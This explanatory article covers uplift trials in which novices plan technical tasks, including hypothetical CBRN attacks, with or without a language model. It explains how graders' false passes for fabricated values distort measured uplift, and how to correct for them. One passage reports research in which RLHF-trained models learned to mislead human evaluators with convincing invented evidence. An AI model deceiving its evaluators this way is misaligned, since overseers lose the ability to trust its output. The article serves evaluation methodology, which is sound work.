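# Mistakes in novices' technical plans with and without a language model, and what they do to measured uplift

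## What the trials compare and how plans go wrong

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, than with only the internet. The improvement is called the uplift. Researchers report it as a difference, such as 12 more points out of 100, or as a ratio, such as twice as many successes. Paskov, Wei and colleagues point out in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026) that the term implies a benefit, which some trials don't find. Their paper draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials in fields including biosecurity, computer security and education.

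In these trials, novices often plan a difficult technical project rather than carry it out, and experts score the plans. The measured uplift depends on how good the plans are and on what the experts notice in them.

### How a planning trial works

In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign participants to a control arm or an assisted arm. Both arms may use the internet, but only the assisted arm may also use a language model. Randomization should make the arms similar in talent and schooling, so a large difference in their work should come from the model. Both arms get the same task and the same time limit, which was up to two days in the trials that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

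Trials differ greatly in size. One of Anthropic's had groups of eight to ten people, according to a summary by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights in which 527 people planned hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. That trial had a third group, whose members planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Helping someone improve a plan is a different benefit from helping them write one from nothing. The errors may differ too, because a revised plan can keep its writer's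 own gaps and add the model's mistakes.

A novice is someone without training in the task's field, but the exact cutoff varies between trials. For the biological assignments, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level life sciences course and excluded anyone who had completed a major or minor in the life sciences.

Keeping language models out of the control arm is difficult. Search engines now include AI-written answers in their results, and participants can cheat by using a chatbot at home. Some trials therefore try to limit the control arm to the internet as it stood in 2023, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities. AI help that reaches the control arm shrinks the difference between the arms and can introduce a model's characteristic mistakes into plans that researchers count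 as unaided.

Participants inevitably know which arm they are in, and their expectations of the model may change how they work. Graders, however, can be blinded. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, two technical experts and two experts in how attackers operate graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Another expert joined when two scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale. Blinding stops graders from rewarding or punishing a plan because its writer used the model, but the model's prose can still affect their scores. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through fluency or length without improving the skill the researchers meant to measure.

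Graders follow a rubric, a list of what to look for and how to score it, so that their judgments are comparable. Gupta and colleagues had technical experts score each stage of a plan separately for accuracy (whether the steps are correct) and completeness (whether the plan accounts for every necessary step and material), then estimate the chance that the stage would succeed. Under other rubrics, graders add up points for the items a plan covers, or count critical failures, which are errors that would each make the whole plan fail.

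Gupta and colleagues call an improvement material only if, among other conditions, it is statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale's range (one point on an 11-point scale). A grading habit that moved one arm's average by one point could therefore create or hide a material improvement.

### Why developers and governments run them, and why on paper

Developers run these trials largely because they have committed to testing their models regularly for dangerous capabilities. According to McCaslin and colleagues, many leading AI companies have done so in their own safety policies and in voluntary commitments to the White House. The policies often define the danger by what a model helps its users do. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 concerns whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate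 science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

Testing the model alone does not answer that question. OpenAI argued for human participants in *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* because people get better information from a model than a fixed list of questions does, by tailoring their requests, correcting its mistakes and following up. Novices can also do worse than the fixed list if they ask poor questions or believe a wrong answer. A trial with people captures both effects. It also takes much more work than an automated test, and Anthropic may skip it for a model that does not advance frontier capabilities, since the result would be unlikely to change the company's assessment.

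Governments want to know which potential attackers language models help. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a trial with 157 participants. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The institute was interested in people less skilled than expert hackers. The participants attempted the hacking exercises themselves, so the researchers could see who succeeded.

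Nobody can test a weapons plan that way. Gupta and colleagues write that researchers "cannot and must not" permit it outside a controlled sandbox, and acknowledge that their experts' feasibility ratings are therefore projections. A laboratory trial with a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one avoids part of the problem, but the substitute may not behave like the original, and a laboratory can rarely equip participants for every technique they might choose. Such trials are also slow and expensive. Researchers must watch the participants directly to collect data and keep them safe, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025).

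On paper, by contrast, participants can safely choose any route, but the exercise is less realistic. Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed found paper plans "highly dubious" as a stand-in for real threats. Anthropic calls its own text-based trials imperfect proxies, since a real attacker would also need hands-on skill, materials and persistence. And because nobody carries out the plans, a grader who approves a flawed one can't learn of the mistake from a failed attempt.

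### Four kinds of error

A workable plan is one that would succeed if a competent person carried it out as written. Four kinds of error can make a plan unworkable, or just worse than it should be:

- An omission is a needed step, material or condition that the plan leaves out.
- A vague step is one that the writer names but does not specify well enough for anyone to carry it out.
- A fabrication is a specific detail, source or value that the writer or the model made up.
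- A quantitative error is a wrong number, unit, ratio or calculation in an otherwise complete step.

These types of error can overlap. If a model invents a temperature and gets it wrong, the result is both a fabrication and a quantitative error. An invented temperature can also happen to be right, so that the step works. It is still a fabrication because the model had no basis for it, but a grader who sees only the finished plan often cannot tell.

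A school experiment shows all four kinds. Suppose a teacher asks pupils to plan a test of how much more yeast grows with sugar than without it. A pupil working without a model might write:

> Put some yeast in two jars of warm water and add sugar to one of them. Leave them for a while. Then look at a drop from each jar under the microscope and see which has more yeast.

A pupil with a model might hand in something like this:

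> Make a 20% glucose stock. For the 5% sugar flask, add 10 mL of stock to 40 mL of nutrient broth. For the sugar-free flask, use 10 mL of water instead of the stock. Add 0.05 g of dried baker's yeast to each flask and keep both at 30 °C for 24 hours, following the Harland and Osei school protocol of 2014. Count the cells in a counting chamber at the start and at the end.

There is no Harland and Osei protocol. The other errors are as follows.

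| Plan | Passage | Kind of error | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | "some yeast" | Vague step | Reading the plan |
| Unaided | "leave them for a while" | Vague step | Reading the plan |
| Unaided | No count at the start | Omission | Some experience of experiments |
| Unaided | No nutrients besides sugar | Omission | Knowing what yeast needs to multiply |
| Assisted | 10 mL of stock in 40 mL of broth | Quantitative error | Redoing the calculation |
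| Assisted | The Harland and Osei protocol | Fabrication | Searching for the source |

The dilution error is easy to make. Going from 20% to 5% is a fourfold dilution, so 10 mL of stock needs 30 mL of broth, for a total of 40 mL. The writer added 40 mL of broth instead, which leaves the 2 g of glucose from the stock in 50 mL, a concentration of 4%.

### Visible and hidden errors

A visible error is one that a grader notices by reading the plan, while a hidden error comes to light only when someone checks a source, redoes a calculation or carries out the step. Whether an error is visible depends on the grader and the marking instructions as well as the kind of error, so omissions and vague steps are not always visible, and fabrications and quantitative errors are not always hidden. For example, yeast needs a source of nitrogen as well as sugar to keep multiplying, and the unaided yeast plan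 uses plain sugar water, which has none. A biology teacher would probably notice the omission at once, but a history teacher covering the lesson would not. Similarly, a laboratory technician who dilutes solutions every day may spot the 40 mL error, while a biology teacher with thirty plans to mark misses it. The same teacher would catch it if the marking instructions said to recompute every dilution.

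In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists assess a model's answers about the scientists' own papers. Which errors were found depended on both the grader and the method of checking. In one case, the model described how an array of microphones was tested. A model developer noted that the answer lacked detail and crucial information. An expert on the array noticed this too, but also saw that the model had the order of the tests wrong. The scientists readily noticed incorrect or incomplete answers unaided, and a structured list of error types appeared to help them find subtle fabrications and citation errors they had overlooked.

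In a planning trial, the participant reads the model's output before the grader sees the plan. In testing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that people who know how to challenge the model's recommendations catch its errors more often, while people who do not know how tend to carry the errors forward. Novices are by definition poorly placed to challenge the model, so mistakes that an expert user would have removed can reach the grader.

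How easily a grader can find an error is a poor guide to how much harm it does. "Leave them for a while" is obviously vague, but a competent person would wait about a day without being told. The missing nitrogen could ruin the experiment, since the yeast may ferment the sugar and hardly multiply. In the assisted plan, the dilution error gives the pupil a 4% solution instead of a 5% one, but the comparison with the sugar-free flask is still valid. The invented protocol does no harm either, because 24 hours at 30 °C is a reasonable choice. If the plan had specified 60 °C, the heat would have killed the yeast, and an unsure grader might have accepted the number because it had a citation. That would have been a false pass, which is an unworkable plan or step that a grader accepts as workable.

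### The hypothesis, in two parts

A common hypothesis about planning trials is that novices without a model write plans like the first pupil's, novices with a model write plans like the second's, and graders spot the flaws in the first kind more easily. The claim about how the plans differ and the claim about what graders notice need separate evidence.

One claim is that the writers make different kinds of error in each arm, with more omissions and vague steps in the control arm and more fabrications and quantitative errors in the assisted arm. This could well be false, because an unaided novice can copy a wrong figure from a web forum, and a model can leave out a step that practitioners take for granted.

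The other claim is that graders miss or forgive the errors typical of assisted plans more often than those typical of unaided plans. This could be false even if the arms make different errors, for instance because the graders look up every reference and recompute every figure. Graders could also miss or forgive some kinds of error more than others while both arms make the same kinds in the same proportions, in which case this tendency would not favor either arm. The hypothesis predicts a lopsided result only if both claims are true.

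Even then, grading could bias the result in either direction. It would inflate the measured uplift if teachers gave the second pupil credit for exact figures and passed a version with the yeast at 60 °C. It could also make the benefit look smaller than it is. A teacher might mark the second pupil down heavily for the fictitious protocol, which does no harm, and read the first plan generously, filling in the nutrients and the waiting time without noticing that the pupil never wrote them down.

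Grading distorts measured uplift when it changes which steps or groups of people appear to benefit, or which models appear to help. Suppose the teachers grading the plans recompute the dilutions but never check the growing conditions against a protocol. They will then overestimate how much the model helps with choosing those conditions, and they may rank a model that invents temperatures above one that leaves them blank.

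## How missed errors change the measured benefit

How much grading errors can change measured uplift depends on how often graders accept plans that work and how often they accept plans that don't. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and their arithmetic applies to plans with little change.

### From workable plans to accepted plans

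In either arm, let p be the true share of plans that are workable. Graders accept some fraction S of the workable plans. They also accept some fraction F of the unworkable ones, which is the false-pass rate. The share of all plans that they accept, q, is then

> q = S·p + F·(1 − p)

Suppose 1,000 people each write a plan without a model, and 5% of the plans are workable. If S is 0.9 and F is 0.02, graders accept 45 of the 50 workable plans and 19 of the 950 unworkable ones. The total is 64, so q is 0.064. About 30% of the accepted plans would fail, even though the graders are quite accurate.

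Whether q is too high or too low depends on how common workable plans are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked this out for language models that grade other models' answers. A judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones will overstate accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understate it when it is above. For the graders in the example above, the crossover is at about 17%, so their count will be too high if fewer novices than that can write a workable plan.

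### Equal error in both arms

If S and F are the same in both arms, subtracting one arm's q from the other's gives a simple result. Writing 0 for the control arm and 1 for the assisted arm,

> q₁ − q₀ = (S − F)·(p₁ − p₀)

Grader error that is equal in both arms shrinks the measured difference, because S − F is less than 1 unless the graders are perfect. Suppose the model raises the share of workable plans from 5% to 10%, a true difference of 5 points. With S at 0.9 and F at 0.02 in both arms, the measured difference is 4.4 points. With F at 0.25 instead, it is about 3.3 points. But as long as graders accept workable plans more often than unworkable ones, equal error cannot reverse a difference or create one where none exists.

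The ratio between the arms, by contrast, is exactly right if graders never pass an unworkable plan, even if they reject half of the workable ones, because S cancels out. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021) show this in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, using a hypothetical drug trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of the others truly respond. The measured ratio stays at 2 however many responders the test misses, but a false-positive rate of 5% lowers it to 1.88. False passes lower the ratio more when success is rare. With the same 5% rate and true shares of 10% and 5%, it falls from 2 to about 1.5.

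Shrinkage also makes real effects harder to detect. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* concerns a trial with 2,512 patients, enough to detect a difference of 5.4 points if software classified every outcome correctly. The smallest detectable difference grows at an increasing rate as the software's accuracy falls, but it stays under 10 points even when a fifth of the outcomes are misclassified. Most planning trials are far smaller and can tolerate less loss of statistical power.

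### Unequal error

When S and F differ between the arms, the measured difference has two more terms:

> q₁ − q₀ = (S₀ − F₀)·(p₁ − p₀) + (F₁ − F₀)·(1 − p₁) + (S₁ − S₀)·p₁

The term (S₀ − F₀)·(p₁ − p₀) is the real benefit, shrunk as before. The rest of the measured benefit comes from differential grader error, which means graders make mistakes at different rates in the two arms. A difference in F between the arms usually distorts the result more than an equal difference in S, because unworkable plans usually outnumber workable ones. If 10% of the assisted plans are workable, a one-point difference in F changes the result nine times as much as a one-point difference in S.

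The table shows two cases with the same control arm. Differential error inflates uplift in one and masks it in the other.

| | Control arm | Assisted arm, inflation | Assisted arm, masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of workable plans (p) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Workable plans accepted (S) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| False-pass rate (F) | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Observed share accepted (q) | 0.064 | 0.315 | 0.096 |
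| True ratio to control arm | – | 2 | 4 |
| Measured ratio to control arm | – | 4.9 | 1.5 |

In the inflation case, the model doubles the share of workable plans but appears to increase it almost fivefold. About 21 points of the 25-point difference between the arms are extra false passes. Even if the model had given no help, graders would have accepted 28% of the assisted plans, more than four times the share they accepted in the control arm.

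F, the share of unworkable plans whose fatal errors graders miss, can be higher in the assisted arm even if graders don't favor that arm, because F is an average over the ways plans fail. Suppose graders miss 2% of fatal omissions and 48% of fatal invented values, whoever wrote the plan. If every unworkable control plan fails through an omission, while the unworkable assisted plans split evenly between omissions and invented values, F is 2% in the control arm and 25% in the assisted arm. Blinding the graders would not change either figure.

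Prejudice can add to the gap if graders can tell which plans were written with a language model. *Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee* discusses a similar risk in a cancer-screening trial, where reviewers with beliefs about screening had to assign causes of death. Those beliefs are unlikely to favor either arm if reviewers can guess a patient's arm no better than chance. A grader who recognizes a chatbot's prose will guess better than chance, so the grader's beliefs could favor one arm.

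There is good evidence that false-pass rates depend on how the text was produced. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct. Some of the output came from before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce output that people approve of, and some came from after it. The evaluators didn't know which was which. On programming problems, they passed 29.6% of the wrong programs from before the training and 47.9% of those from after it. On questions about a long passage, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the training and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed, so nearly all of the apparent improvement was not real.

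Fabrication was part of the reason. The models invented evidence both before and after the training, but the earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators found the later ones more convincing. The models were small and are now long out of date, and the study did not compare them with human novices. We therefore can't use its rates to estimate F in a planning trial, but they make 25% look quite possible.

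Automated graders can be lenient too. *Idea2Plan* (2025), a benchmark for research planning, is closer to the planning trials because its judges mark whole plans against yes-or-no questions. It compared several language models' grading with that of human experts on 30 plans, and every model wrongly passed more items than it wrongly failed.

In the masking case, the model quadruples the share of workable plans, but graders accept only 40% of the workable assisted plans. They might do this if they reject plans for slips that a competent person would easily fix, such as an obviously mistyped unit or a fictitious reference beside a correct value. Some automated graders are this strict. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers tended to inflate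 minor issues, one of three weaknesses behind most of their incorrect criticisms. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites similar work on essay grading, in which language models penalized small errors that human graders discounted. A human expert who finds one fictitious reference might also stop trusting the rest of the plan, but these studies did not test that.

Researchers can check whether grading error is the same in both conditions. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, used a language model to grade documents and had people regrade some of them. On one task the model's scores rose strongly with word count (a correlation of 0.65), which could bias the comparison if one group wrote longer documents. The model also scored documents about 5 points higher than people did, but this gap appeared similar in both conditions.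 The check was weak because it covered only 61 documents and the human graders agreed only modestly with each other.

### Recovering the true shares

If researchers know S and F, they can work backwards from q:

> p = (q − F) / (S − F)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), after showing that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. It recovers the true shares in both cases above:

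- Control arm: (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.05
- Assisted arm, inflation: (0.315 − 0.25) / (0.9 − 0.25) = 0.10
- Assisted arm, masking: (0.096 − 0.02) / (0.4 − 0.02) = 0.20

Each line uses the S and F of its own arm. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, also correct each group separately, and allow shared values only where the error rates can be assumed equal. In the inflation case, applying the control arm's rates to the assisted arm would give a workable share of 0.34 and a ratio of 6.7, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 4.9. Pooling the arms, with 100 plans in each, would give an average false-pass rate of about 13% and a corrected control-arm share of minus 9%, which is impossible.

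Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Two language models judged the answers of two others, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Their raw verdicts put Gemma 12 or 13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 22 or 33 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful. For one judge, the interval ran from about −64 to +53 points.

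Those intervals are wide because the correction divides by S − F. When graders barely distinguish good work from bad, S − F is close to zero, and small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result. Even good tests can leave a lot of uncertainty. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, mostly because the test had been validated on only 32 women without HIV. A planning trial would have the same problem. If experts thoroughly checked 100 unworkable assisted plans to estimate the F of 0.25 in the inflation case, the uncertainty in F alone would give the estimate of a true share of 10% a standard error of 6 points.

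Corrected ratios are especially sensitive to the assumed error rates. Cappelleri and Chambers reanalyzed a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) in which 48% of treated men and 14% of men on placebo reached a score that counted as normal function. They assumed the same error rates in both arms, including a false-positive rate of 12%. Correction raised the ratio of the two success rates from 3.5 to 18.8, because nearly all of the placebo group's successes could have been false positives. Assuming a rate of 13% would roughly double the ratio again, and at 14% the placebo group's corrected success rate would be negative. Correction changed the difference between the arms much less, from 34 to 41 percentage points, and raising the assumed false-positive rate by another point would hardly change it.

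Since 2025, researchers have applied the correction to grading by language models. Lee and colleagues tested it on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They treated the human votes as the truth and used a tenth of them to estimate a judge's error rates. The correction brought the average bias in the win rate close to zero for all six models they studied. The method relies on the judge making errors at the same rates in the labeled sample as in the rest of the data, which may not hold in a planning trial if the graders check some kinds of plan better than others.

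Elsewhere the correction has made very little difference or left a lot of doubt:

- *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it to estimate how many add-ons for AI agents have security flaws. The share rose only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the classifier's missed flaws and false alarms nearly canceled out.
- Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, used it to estimate how often language models agree with authoritarian statements. Three of the corrected confidence intervals reached 100%, and one of those began at 33%.
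- *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used it on a model's reading of police crash reports, but only among reports that an initial search had picked out, where 78% were true cases. For an outcome that occurs once in a thousand reports, even a slightly imperfect classifier would produce more false positives than true cases, and the corrected count would be meaningless.

The correction also cannot help when graders accept nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated quality check on a food-ordering chatbot that flagged none of 100 conversations, although human review confirmed 23 defects in them. When q is zero, the formula returns zero or a negative number for any value of S. The same would happen in a planning trial whose graders rejected every plan in both arms.

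### Points for invented values

Suppose two novices each plan a footbridge over a garden stream, one of them with a language model. The rubric has five one-point items, and the grader gives the point for any plausible entry.

| Rubric item | Unaided plan | Points | Assisted plan | Points if nobody checks | Points after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the stream | Measured | 1 | Measured | 1 | 1 |
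| Order of work | Sensible | 1 | Sensible | 1 | 1 |
| Thickness of the beams | "Strong beams" | 0 | Invented, too thin | 1 | 0 |
| Depth of the footings | Missing | 0 | Invented, too shallow | 1 | 0 |
| Type of bolts | Missing | 0 | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 2 | | 5 | 3 |

An omission or a vague step earns no points, but an invented value earns full credit if nobody checks it. The assisted plan therefore appears to be three points better, when its real advantage is one point for the bolts. Neither plan would get anyone across the stream.

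Tests of language models reward guessing in the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A score that counts only right answers puts the older model ahead, even though it made nearly three times as many errors. If each wrong answer lost a point, the older model would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

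OpenAI recommends penalizing confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty. The right penalty is less obvious for plans. If graders deducted a point for each wrong value in the footbridge plans, the assisted plan would score 1 and the unaided plan 2. That seems fair if the builder would notice the measurements missing from the unaided plan and look them up, but would trust the invented ones in the assisted plan. It would be too harsh if the builder always recalculated the beams, since the assisted plan at least has the right bolts. Graders also can't penalize invented values they fail to detect.

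The same scoring habit distorts the results for individual steps. In the footbridge rubric, the assisted plan gains a point each for the beams, the footings and the bolts, but the gains for the beams and footings are false. A grader can check those two entries only with a load calculation or some knowledge of the soil.

The formula for q gives the size of such a distortion across a whole trial. Suppose the model raises the share of correct entries from 30% to 40% at an easily checked step but leaves it at 30% at a hard-to-check step. Graders accept 90% of correct entries at both steps in both arms. They also pass 2% of incorrect or missing entries, except at the hard-to-check step in the assisted arm, where they pass 40% because the model fills in values that unaided novices leave blank. The measured uplift is about 9 percentage points at the easily checked step and 27 at the hard-to-check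 one. A developer reading these results would wrongly conclude that the model helps more at the hard-to-check step.

Graders can also be too strict on difficult steps, which would hide real uplift there. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) compared how language models and teaching assistants graded students' work. The most accurate model matched the assistants' grades 89% of the time overall, but accuracy fell as low as 55% on items that came late in the problem or involved several connected relationships. On the hardest items, most of the models graded much too low, while Gemma 3 consistently graded too high. Two trials with identical plans could therefore show uplift at different steps if they used different automated graders.

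A grader can also misclassify mistakes when the rubric has no category for them. In the food-ordering chatbot that Zhang and colleagues studied, a language model graded conversations on intent, brand voice and personalization. In one set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about mistakes in customers' carts or in confirming their orders. The rubric had no category for such mistakes, and the model recorded 113 of the notes as problems with brand voice.

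## Plans by students alone and protocols by models alone

Researchers have studied unaided novices and models separately, and found that both leave things out or stay vague, and both invent details or get numbers wrong. This differs from the hypothesis, in which novices make the first kind of mistake and models make the second.

### Students who design experiments

The Experimental Design Ability Test takes most students 10 to 12 minutes. They read that advertisements claim ginseng, a herbal product, improves endurance, and they describe how they would investigate whether this is true. A grader gives a point for each of ten elements. The first is realizing that an experiment could test the claim. Later ones include saying how to measure endurance, giving some people a placebo, using a large sample and repeating the experiment.

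Sirum and Humburg, in *Bioscene* (2011), gave 267 students in an introductory course for non-biology majors a test of experimental design that awards one point for each of ten elements. Average starting scores were 3.6 in one set of classes and 3.3 in the other, so a typical answer lacked six or seven elements. By the end of the term, the average was 6.6 in classes where students had designed their own experiments and 4.0 in the others.

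Novices omit some parts of a plan more often than others. Nejedlý and Vojíř used categories derived from the same test to analyze plans by 51 Czech lower secondary students for six biology tasks. Most students saw that they needed to observe or test something, and they often named what they would observe and which instruments they would use.

A score that only adds points for elements present can show that novices leave a lot out, but not whether what they do write is true. Researchers still score the test this way. In *Length of course-based undergraduate research experiences (CURE) impacts student learning* (2023), graders recorded only whether each of the ten elements was present in answers from 1,187 students. Novices may be known for leaving things out partly because of how researchers score their answers.

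*How Students Think about Experimental Design* (Brownell, Wenderoth and colleagues, 2014) also examined the content of students' answers. The researchers gave a large introductory biology class a longer, 17-point version of the test. Most answers never mentioned sample size or repetition, perhaps because nothing in the question prompted students to mention them. Students also filled in worksheets, in groups of two or three, that asked directly about both. Some groups planned an experiment with poppies, and others interpreted made-up data. Two raters set aside the answers that were too vague to classify and looked for false ideas in the rest. The researchers later gave the data-interpretation questions to biology majors in senior-level courses.

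| Question | Too vague to classify | Some false idea, among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you choose that number of poppies? | 47% | 75% |
| Why is sample size important? | 13% | 70% |
| Should you repeat the experiment? | 12% | 63% |
| Why was the experiment repeated? | 17% | 81% |
| Sample size (seniors) | – | 43% |
| Repetition (seniors) | – | 44% |

Students who don't mention sample size unprompted will often say something wrong about it when asked. The most common mistake, in about 38% of the classifiable answers, was to think that a large sample eliminates chance, outliers or unwanted variables, when it only reduces their influence. A planning trial could have the same effect if participants must fill in a template with a heading for every part of the plan, because some of the control arm's omissions would then become confident mistakes.

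A reader could easily miss such mistakes, because the students are right to want a large sample. Brownell and colleagues count "a larger sample gives more accurate data" as false, since a biased sample stays biased however large it is. Yet Sirum and Humburg's rubric gives a point for understanding that a larger sample makes for better data, so it could give credit for the same sentence that Brownell and colleagues count as an error. Training did not remove this belief, which appeared in 32% of the seniors' answers and 16% of the beginners'.

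Dasgupta, Anderson and Pelaez (2014), in *Development and Validation of a Rubric for Diagnosing Students’ Experimental Design Knowledge*, catalogued such errors from more than 1,100 answers by first-year biology majors. The students planned experiments on the growth of shrimp, a drug for high blood pressure, and birds' avoidance of pesticide granules. They had up to half an hour and were not supposed to consult other sources. Many of the catalogued errors are omissions, such as proposing no measurement, not assigning treatments at random, or testing each treatment only once. Vague answers went into a separate category, "lack of evidence". One student proposed to "measure effect" on the shrimp without saying that the effect of interest was growth.

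Other entries are confident mistakes. One student planned to give the blood pressure drug to the younger, healthier participants and use the older ones as the control group. The drug could then appear to work even if it did nothing. The same student excluded everyone over 35, a precise limit that would have made the participants unrepresentative of people with high blood pressure. Another student, working without a chatbot, made up the claim that shrimp of a single species are genetically identical.

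A trained reader should immediately notice the problem with the two drug groups, but a grader who checks only for a treatment, a control group and an outcome could mark all three as present.

Dasgupta and colleagues counted students' difficulties in a random sample of answers, with 40 from the start of the course and 40 from the end for each task. At the end, more than half of the students still had difficulty with treatments and control groups, whichever task they did. But these counts do not show whether omissions or false statements were more common, because any flaw in an area counted as a difficulty. A student who forgot to replicate a treatment and a student who claimed that using one species eliminates natural variation would both be counted as having difficulty with variability.

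These students are also only a rough guide to the control arm of a planning trial. They had minutes instead of days, and little was at stake. The tasks mostly tested whether students could set up a fair comparison and needed few exact quantities, so students had little chance to make quantitative errors. A control-arm participant can also look things up online.

### Models that write protocols

Before a machine can read DNA from individual cells, a laboratory has to attach short synthetic sequences to the DNA fragments. Some of these sequences identify the cell each fragment came from. *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (Poon, Goneos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could work out such procedures from the original papers, manuals and supplementary files, without searching the web. The agents had to reconstruct the finished molecules, the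 synthetic sequences, and every intermediate molecule and operation. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents usually got the outline right but some details wrong. In one comparison, each model exactly reproduced the finished molecules for only three to five of 20 protocols. The researchers then analyzed errors in 100 outputs, one from each of ten systems on each of ten protocols.

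| Discrepancy | Outputs with at least one |
|---|---|
| Molecule with the wrong strands, order, pairing or architecture | 100 |
| Wrong connection between steps, or wrong account of which products to keep | 100 |
| Missing or incomplete information that the documents supply | 88 |
| Added content that the documents do not support | 77 |
| Wrong operation, or an operation on the wrong molecule | 24 |
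| Sequence or strand in the wrong orientation | 8 |

At least 65 of the 100 outputs must have both left something out and added something unsupported, because the counts for the two errors, 88 and 77, add up to 165.

Software found the discrepancies by matching the molecules and steps in each output with those in a reference record. Items missing from the output lower its completeness score, and extra items lower its precision score. The reference records came from an open collection that specialists had compiled by hand. Before the comparison, an AI agent checked the records against the source documents and proposed corrections, and a human expert decided which to accept.

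The categories overlap because one mistake can cause several discrepancies. If an agent describes an intermediate molecule wrongly, the software may fail to match it with the right one in the record, and the steps leading to and from it will look wrong too. A badly garbled molecule could count as both a missing item and an unsupported addition. The table records only whether an output had at least one discrepancy of each type, so an output with one stray added sequence counts the same as one in which half the procedure was invented.

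Not every unsupported addition is a fabrication. Poon and colleagues acknowledge that the software can penalize chemically valid reconstructions that represent the procedure differently from the record. For instance, an agent might include a real intermediate step that the record omits. The figure of 77 is therefore the number of outputs with extra material, some of which may have been correct.

The audit also found errors by the specialists. Of 69 confirmed problems that the researchers summarized, 54 were mistakes in the original human-made records. One record labeled a six-letter stretch of DNA as a tag for individual molecules, but the source described it as a barcode for a well in a laboratory plate. This reference work by human experts contained the kind of error that people associate with language models, which looks reasonable until someone checks the source.

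The researchers also gave three models only the names of the protocols, without any documents. On average, the models reconstructed the finished molecules more accurately than they had from the documents, although the improvement was statistically significant only for Claude. But the number of exact reconstructions fell from 13 out of 60 to 8. A novice who asks a chatbot for a procedure without supplying the relevant paper may get a similar answer, one that is mostly right and whose errors are hard to find without the original.

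Models have omitted details from protocols before. In *BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 converted 100 published biology protocols into a simplified programming language, and a laboratory scientist compared the results with the originals line by line. The scientist made no changes to 59 of the conversions. The most common error in the rest was a number without a unit, even though the software was supposed to send such numbers back to the model for correction. A competent scientist could usually have managed without the unit. The more harmful errors were also mostly omissions, such as missing details of a technique or the unexplained composition of a material, even though GPT-4 had been given the full protocol.

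A model has more chances to make both kinds of mistake in a longer document. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) studied software that drafts summaries of laboratory and animal studies for applications to the US Food and Drug Administration to test new drugs in people. The software used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, to summarize more than 30,000 pages of reports from two past applications by the drug company Takeda. A regulatory writer scored the drafts, and an expert panel analyzed their errors.

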